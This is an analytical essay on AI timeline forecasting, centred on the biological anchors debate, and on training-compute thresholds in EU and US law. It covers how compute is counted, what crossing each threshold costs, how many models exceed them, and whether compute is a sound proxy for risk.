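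Crox's scenarios can now be partly checked. In the central scenario, AI would be able to automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August fits this well, although it comes from one company and measures work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. In the aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026. METR's finding in November that models couldn't design useful AI evaluations is strong evidence against that.

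### Were the anchors right?

Alexander argues that the strange anchors did little harm because the high and low ones cancelled out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, since that anchor's median of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP is close to the weighted average of all six.

But the cancellation doesn't make the middle anchor correct. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives the analogy of an economist whose growth forecast includes both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. The essay accepts that rough guesses can work when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly offset each other, but it objects to averaging guesses based on things that may have nothing to do with the answer, such as the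 computation done by worms.

Alexander also dismisses the short-horizon anchor, arguing that AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't human-level. That argument confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's horizon is the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's is the amount of data needed to judge a change during training. Developers train models mostly to predict one token at a time, a horizon of about a second, and the models can then do much longer tasks. That makes short-horizon training look more promising, as Cotra argued in 2022. However, reinforcement learning on long tasks lengthens the training horizon.

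The choice of anchor matters more than Alexander suggests. The short- and long-horizon anchors differ by five orders of magnitude, a gap that takes about 13 years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth and almost five years at 12-fold.

We can't tell from the compute used so far which anchor is best, because Cotra's estimates are in FLOP with 2020 methods and we don't know how much software has improved since then. If software progress has been threefold a year, Grok 4's training compute was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime anchor and far below the others. If it has been tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the equivalent was $5 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, half the median of the short-horizon anchor. The lifetime anchor now looks somewhat too low, since a model has passed its median without having an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. The other anchors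 can't be properly scored until human-level AI exists and someone knows how much compute it took to train.

### The main criticisms

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this whole method of forecasting. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's forecasts of the 1980s. He argues that we can learn very little from the brain's computation about when AI will arrive, because developers won't build it the way nature built the brain. He also expected researchers to find a new approach before they could afford the amounts of compute in Cotra's report.

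Cotra partly answered this objection by arguing that her method describes a brute-force route, so it gives a soft upper limit on the date. She thought it probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of unforeseen obstacles, and understated the chance in the long term, because researchers would find other routes. This is reasonable, but it makes her median of 2050 doubtful as a central forecast.

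Alexander replies that no new paradigm has appeared and that progress has mostly followed the smooth trends Cotra relied on. *Contra Alexander* counters that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because developers can now make models more capable through longer answers as well as larger training runs. But it concedes that reasoning models feel less like a new paradigm than transformers did when they replaced recurrent networks. Reasoning was important, but by Ho and Berg's estimate it was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, or only about two years of software progress at a threefold gain per year. Reasoning helps explain why Cotra's forecast was too slow, but it didn't make effective compute useless as a measure.

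Yudkowsky looks closer to the truth about the date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had offered even odds on 2030 in a bet, though not entirely seriously.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's report depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. He also objected that its software forecast relied on a single paper about image recognition. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a seemingly complicated model depended on one or two weak guesses. The growth calculations above support the point about weak guesses. They also treat compute and software as separate trends, but some designs become more valuable at larger scale, so slower growth in compute could slow software progress too.

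Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, said the model was overconfident because it used single values for key trends instead of ranges. For example, if effective compute grew 12-fold a year from 2020, by 2030 it would exceed about 40% of Cotra's distribution of requirements. Giving that growth rate a one-in-four chance would have doubled her probability for 2030 from 8% to about 16%. Cotra did let readers change the inputs, but few would have known which ones to change.

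A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure shaped the result, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if a better software estimate had given a date that seemed too early. The commenter cites as evidence that the 2022 revision found several ways to shorten the forecast without simply raising the rate of software progress. Alexander answers that Cotra had little choice, because hardly any research on software progress existed, and that a higher estimate would still have left the forecast too late. The arithmetic supports his second point, because the 12 orders of magnitude would have taken until about 2044 even if Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate without slowing it. Motives are hard to test, but Cotra herself wrote in 2022 that she felt pressure both to change her mind slowly and to agree with friends who expected AI soon.

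### Forecasts in late 2026

Newer forecasts mostly still use effective compute but drop the biological anchors. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, links effective compute to METR's time horizon in its AI Futures Model. It then estimates the horizon at which AI could automate coding and simulates how much faster research would become. According to Alexander, the team guessed that serious self-improvement would begin at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though the equivalent horizon on METR's scale could be quite different.

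If the threshold is one working month, or about 167 hours, it is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR considers reliably measurable. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, those doublings would take just under two years. The threshold is still a guess, but researchers can compare it with what current models do, which was impossible with the evolution anchor. However, success on well-defined tasks of a given length may not carry over to open-ended research.

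The world's supply of chips may also slow the trend, because training compute can't outgrow it indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much less than the fivefold growth in frontier training compute.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, which was more optimistic than most, was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. The predictions covered benchmarks, revenue and other near-term measures, so the results are only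 indirect evidence about when AI will match people at everything.

Expert views still differ by a decade or more. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, but he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

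## Compute thresholds in law

The European Union, the US government, California and New York have all used training compute to decide which AI models their rules cover. The best-known thresholds are $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU and $10^{26}$ in the United States. Governments have chosen this measure even though a number in a statute stays fixed until someone amends the law, while forecasters can revise an estimate of training compute whenever new data arrive.

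### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, set a threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can produce text or speech, or make images or video from a written description.

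The Commission chose $10^{23}$ FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. GPT-3, at $3 \times 10^{23}$, would be above it. Exceeding the threshold only suggests that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below the threshold. One of the eight models the Commission lists to support the figure used only $7.5 \times 10^{22}$. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

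Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Heavier duties begin at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model above that amount has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes such a model as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, law as of 27 July 2026). The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Open-source release brings no exemption above the threshold.

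These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Rebuttal, designation and amendment

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing $10^{25}$ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, which means a notification can be due before the model has been trained.

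The provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which can submit benchmark results or forecasts from scaling laws. Safety measures don't help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

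This defence gets easier as AI advances, because a model is compared with the best models of the day. A model trained with $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would have been near the frontier in early 2023, but that is about 1/45 of what Grok 4 used in 2025. The Commission has said it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Rebuttals can therefore make up for an outdated threshold, but each rebuttal covers only one model.

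The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

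The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would use a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Either body can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period.

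### What the Commission counts

For the $10^{25}$ threshold, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

Compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the total if the data is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of it. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes compute used for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments, training reward models, and training a teacher model for distillation.

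A student model's compute total can change greatly depending on whether it includes the compute used to train its teacher. Microsoft's phi-4 total would include the compute used to generate its private synthetic text, but not the compute used to train GPT-4o, which wrote that text. A developer could in principle train a very large model, use it only as a teacher, and release a student that stays below $10^{25}$ FLOP. When a model inherits another's parameters, however, the compute used to train those parameters does count. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is a cut-down copy of its teacher, so on a plain reading its total includes the compute used to train the teacher.

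Mixture-of-experts models are another hard case. The guidelines offer a version of the $6ND$ rule that uses the total number of parameters, but only for some dense models. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would put it well above the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, while counting only the active ones gives about a third of the threshold. The lower figure is correct because the Act refers to computation the developer actually used.

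Providers can estimate total compute from the model's design or from the chips they used, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer could report $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith for a run that took $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so low-precision arithmetic makes a run cheaper without reducing its FLOP count.

### Modified models

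Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the changes are significant, and it treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign that they are. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

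Few modifications use close to the amount of compute that would make a company other than the original developer a provider. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% of the pre-training compute, about a ninth of that amount, yet it greatly changed what the model could do. The Commission, which says it may change the rule, describes it as mainly forward-looking.

### Thresholds in the United States

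President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and to report their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above $10^{20}$ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

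In its last days, the Biden administration issued a set of export rules called the AI Diffusion Framework, which also used $10^{26}$ FLOP to define the "controlled models" that faced special requirements. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

California then put the number into state law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. All frontier developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including revenue from affiliated companies, must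 also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a spending test instead of a revenue test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, a case the EU's count largely misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

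A revenue test makes the heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue as well as the compute used to train its model. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP and still escape those duties because it sells very little.

Congress was considering three major proposals in late 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December.

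### What it costs to cross a threshold

The Commission's guidelines include a worked example with H100 chips, each running at half of a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. The estimates below apply the same assumptions to each threshold, with costs based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
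| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 56,000 | $110,000 | 26 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 5.6 million | $11 million | 2,600 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 56 million | $110 million | 26,000 |

A university group could afford the first of these runs, a well-funded start-up the second, and only a large company or a very well-funded start-up the third. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP also costs close to the $100 million in New York's original bill. These costs cover only one successful run, and developing such a model from scratch can cost many times more once staff and experiments are included.

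The cost of crossing a fixed compute threshold will also halve about every 20 months if the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold a year.

### How many models are above each threshold

In April 2025, Epoch AI's database had about 30 publicly available models above $10^{25}$ FLOP and two above $10^{26}$ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above $10^{23}$ FLOP.

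Two 2026 reports citing Epoch AI give conflicting counts of models above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) gives 12 in April, while its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) gives more than 30 in May. The count of 12 can't cover all known models, because the database already had about 30 a year earlier. More than 30 is plausible as a minimum, but the true number is probably much higher, given how fast training compute has grown.

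Epoch AI estimates that at least Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-5, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, is almost exactly $10^{26}$ FLOP. OpenAI can check its own records, but the estimate is too rough for outsiders to tell whether GPT-5 is above the threshold in California's law.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 both expected rapid growth:

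| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $10^{26}$ FLOP | start of 2027 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | $10^{26}$ FLOP | start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | $10^{26}$ FLOP | end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | $10^{25}$ FLOP | end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

Epoch AI's ranges come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario, whereas Kumar and Manning's are 90% intervals. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest run and the number of models near it. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute used for AI, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The results agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's count doubles each year from 2027, as its central estimates imply, it reaches about 120 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval.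 But both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Epoch AI also expected 10 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2026. Public estimates are too incomplete to show whether that happened, but GPT-5's smaller training run suggests that the count may have grown more slowly than forecast.

Neither forecast is a count of regulated models, because some models are never offered in the EU and others are not general-purpose. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model. The Commission does the same when one provider made them all, but a heavily modified version from another company could add to the legal total. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better guide to the law's reach than any outside estimate.

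### The dispute over the EU's number

*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), published by the Commission, explained that the $10^{25}$ threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. By mid-2025 that group had grown. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states that September but preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

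In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six outside studies on how to classify general-purpose models. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP, with a review twice a year, because the existing one would capture too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. This is the researchers' recommendation, not the Commission's.

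Erben and colleagues recognize that whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. It should fall as methods improve if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain level of ability, but rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the current frontier. Over three years, a threefold annual gain in software efficiency would lower a $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold to about $4 \times 10^{23}$, while fivefold annual growth in frontier compute would raise it to more than $10^{27}$, a difference of over 3,000 times.

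Erben and colleagues suggest using the threshold to pick out the frontier, meaning the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, and it suits a regulator with few staff. But raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP would have left GPT-5 on the borderline when it was one of the best models in the world. The Commission would then have had to rely on designation for a model that the presumption should have covered.

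Another option in the study is a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, such as one tenth of its compute. With Grok 4 as the largest run, that would be $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer planning a model couldn't be sure whether it would be covered, because a rival's larger run could raise the threshold.

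In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass $10^{25}$ FLOP within months. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act but left the threshold and the procedure for designating models unchanged.

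Enforcement therefore began in August with the original threshold. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model above the threshold, even using the low count of models from May.

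## Whether training compute is a good proxy for risk

A unit of 36 people can't examine every AI model on sale in the EU, so it needs an easy way to decide which to examine first. The best-known defence of using training compute for this comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and argue only that it is the best first filter available, provided that regulators then evaluate the models above the threshold.

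Part of the argument for using training compute as a proxy for risk is that more compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so compute tracks risk less well than it tracks loss. If each had a correlation of 0.8, for example, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

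Compute is also a practical measure, because developers know roughly how much a model will take before they train it, the figure is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler conclude that passing a threshold should oblige a company to notify the government and test the model. The test results should then determine which safety measures the model needs, apart from a few precautions such as strong security. Regulators already use simple filters like this elsewhere. The EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although the number of users doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

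### From compute to capability

Sara Hooker (2024) disputes the link between compute and capability in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She reports that the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% on a public leaderboard in about two years. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and search improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. She also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing a threshold of $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP over a higher or lower one.

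She is right about the numbers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise found no research showing that models above $10^{26}$ FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of that threshold mostly chose it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

The improvement in small models is weaker evidence against using compute as a filter, because large developers can use the same better methods. Small models can therefore improve quickly without catching up with the largest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argues that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

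GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at many tasks with probably less training compute, though it still used about ten times the EU's threshold. Compute is a poor way to rank two models whose budgets differ by a factor of five, but it is much better for telling a frontier model from one that used a thousandth as much. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies about 41-fold between a developer's better and worse models, which suggests how large a gap in compute has to be before it reliably shows which model is more capable.

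### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models are riskier. Many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, and Heim and Koessler admit that nobody knows which effect is larger.

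*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker then led, lists other things that affect risk, including the training data, the safety training and how people use the model. Hooker notes that a compute threshold treats two models with equal training compute the same, even if only one has had safety training. She adds that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private information from their training data, and that both problems appear far below any legal threshold.

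Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds only to find models that might cause large-scale harm, not to address toxic text or privacy. They would apply rules on privacy, copyright and discrimination whatever a model's training compute. Safety training also affects a model's risk, but a regulator has to test the model to find out whether that training works, and the threshold only decides which models to test.

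That answer covers only models above the threshold, and a dangerous model below it might never be tested. A first filter can include many harmless models with little downside, but leaving out a dangerous one could do serious harm.

How accurate a compute threshold needs to be also depends on what the rules require of models above it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the threshold for registering large models is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but the government learns much more about what developers are building. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well. But it accepts that restricting a model's release would require carefully weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

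### Knowing and checking the number

Compute has the advantage that regulators can use it before a model is finished. A rule requiring developers to protect a model from theft during training, for example, has to apply before anyone can test the finished model. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can use scaling laws to roughly predict the next model's abilities from its inputs, although this works less well as developers rely more on other ways to improve models.

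Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer can deliberately make a capable model do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but using less compute with the same training method makes the model itself worse. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computing a customer did without seeing its data or model design. The public can't, as the widely differing estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute show, so this advantage depends on regulators having access to company records.

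Hooker objected in 2024 that no law explained how to count training compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled many of the questions about counting for the EU, such as how to treat a mixture-of-experts model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder questions. A model might keep learning after its release, which would make it difficult to separate training from use. Or a model above the threshold might discover a much better architecture, which its developer could use to train an equally capable model below the threshold. American states could answer such questions differently from one another.

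Lawmakers can choose a rule for what compute to count, but no such rule can solve the problem posed by the new architecture, because the second model actually uses less compute.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of $s$ each year. An ability that once took $T_0$ FLOP then takes, after $t$ years,

$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{s^t}$$

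The table compares two rates of software progress with growth in frontier training compute. The starting point for each is a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and frontier compute is assumed to grow fivefold a year.

| Years later | Same ability, software 3-fold a year | Same ability, software 10-fold a year | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 1 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
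| 2 | $10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 3 | $4 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{22}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ |

A threshold that stays at $10^{25}$ FLOP eventually misses some capable models and covers many ordinary ones. After three years, developers can reach the original ability with a small fraction of that compute and avoid the duties. At the chip prices used for the legal thresholds, a successful run would cost about $400,000 if software improves threefold a year, or $11,000 if it improves tenfold a year, compared with $11 million at the start. Cheaper chips would reduce these costs further. Over the same three years, the frontier moves to 125 times the threshold, so the duties also apply to many models that are ordinary by then. Kumar and Manning warn that this could overstretch regulators.

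A regulator can lower the compute threshold as software becomes more efficient, but its rules then reach start-ups and universities. If it instead raises the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs, the rules no longer cover some models with abilities it once thought worth checking.

Heim and Koessler note that the compute threshold may not need to fall as fast as algorithms improve, because society can adapt. For example, if defenders use AI to repair software faster than attackers use it to break in, a given level of hacking ability becomes less dangerous. They also separate two developments that the AI Act mentions together as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms let a model do more with the same compute, while cheaper hardware only lets more developers afford a training run of that size.

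The tenfold column probably overstates the rate of progress for a developer starting from scratch. Gundlach and colleagues found that modern designs help much less at small scale, so progress measured on large models may not apply to a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP. A developer who can train on a stronger model's outputs may reach the same capability sooner.

### Finding the frontier or marking a danger level

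Erben and colleagues distinguish between using compute to find the frontier and using it to mark a danger level, two purposes that need different information. The evidence on what drives AI progress supports the first use but gives little support for the second.

To keep a compute threshold in line with the frontier, a regulator mainly needs to know how fast training compute is growing. If the true rate is within Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold a year, a threshold that rose fivefold a year would be off by less than a factor of two after three years. The regulator could also correct the threshold each year using developers' reports.

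To set a compute threshold that marks a given level of danger, a regulator needs to know how fast software is improving. Anson Ho's 80% interval for that rate is 2-fold to 50-fold a year. After three years, an ability that once took $10^{25}$ FLOP of training could take from $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a range of about 16,000-fold. The rate also differs between abilities, so a threshold adjusted for one kind of danger could be badly wrong for another.

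Some proposals still use training compute as a proxy for risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which would have included DeepSeek-V3's, and monitor those above $10^{22}$. A fixed compute threshold can mark a fixed level of ability only if software stops improving. With tenfold software progress a year, an ability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would take $10^{22}$ in two years. With threefold progress, the same drop would take a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms and let its monitoring body adjust the thresholds. *The Closing Window* warns that regulation through compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

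A threshold that follows the frontier may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones well behind the frontier. Its main value is early warning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, expects abilities to spread from the frontier to many more developers as methods improve, and argues that studying these abilities at the frontier first gives people time to prepare defences. If software progress is threefold a year, developers could reproduce an ability with a tenth of the compute after about two years. With tenfold progress a year, they could do so after one.

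### Four hard cases

A distilled model can stay below the threshold while its teacher is far above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a small model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months and probably used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The threshold fails as a marker of danger in such cases, but it is better at identifying frontier developers, because the developer of the small model usually also has a larger one that is covered. If another company trains the small model on the large one's outputs, however, the duties may apply only to the large model's developer.

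Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of the total. Counting post-training is sensible, but the total would still understate its effect on capability. Even at 20% of the total, post-training adds only a quarter to pre-training compute, while Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning techniques brought a gain of about tenfold.

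Heim and Koessler suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training, but reasoning alone would have used that up. They also predicted that post-training was unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On Ho and Berg's estimate this was roughly right, but even a tenfold gain is as large as the gap between the EU and American compute thresholds.

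**A model that thinks for longer.** Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

$$10^{24 + 0.7 \times 4} \approx 6 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP,}$$

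which Ord rounds to $10^{27}$. It would be below both main legal thresholds but perform like a model above them.

The rule has limits because it rests on research from before reasoning models, and because many ways of using more inference compute stop helping after a while. The point at which they stop helping was moving quickly when Ord wrote, and OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Also, if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks, so an ability that depends on long reasoning spreads more slowly than one built in during training.

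But an attacker may need only a few answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP has about 90 billion parameters. If its normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or around 40 minutes on one B200 chip at 40% of its peak speed. A small group could afford a thousand such answers.

Ord doesn't think regulators can simply count inference compute toward existing thresholds. Those thresholds apply to the model itself, whereas one that included inference would depend on how each person used the model. He suggests keeping a high threshold for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Having two thresholds would be more complicated and leave more room for dispute. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that training thresholds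 are still a useful first screen but that governments also need rules for how companies run their models.

Compute is only weakly linked to capability in specialised biology models. According to Heim and Koessler, biological design tools generally take about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, depend more on the quality of their data, and have no well-established scaling laws. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover a great many laboratories. Hooker found that one model had already exceeded the biology threshold in Biden's executive order sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones. The order's definition also left out general-purpose models that had also learned some biology. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in this field, and the evidence they give suggests that it doesn't.

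### What the alternatives require

Researchers don't agree on what should replace training compute as a proxy for risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts compute, which is easy to measure but may track risk poorly, with data on how people use a released model, which may track risk well but are hard to collect. The main proposals differ in what information a regulator would need and when the regulator would need it.

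| Trigger | What the regulator must know | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | The model's training compute | Before training | Drifts as software and the frontier move |
| Compute that rises on a schedule | Also how fast the frontier will grow | Before training | Goes wrong if growth changes |
| A fraction of the largest run | Also rivals' training compute | Before training, if rivals report | One company's run changes another's duties |
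| Effective compute | Also the gain over a reference method | Mostly after training | Depends on the test |
| Capability tests | What the model can do at its best | During or after training | A low score may be misleading |
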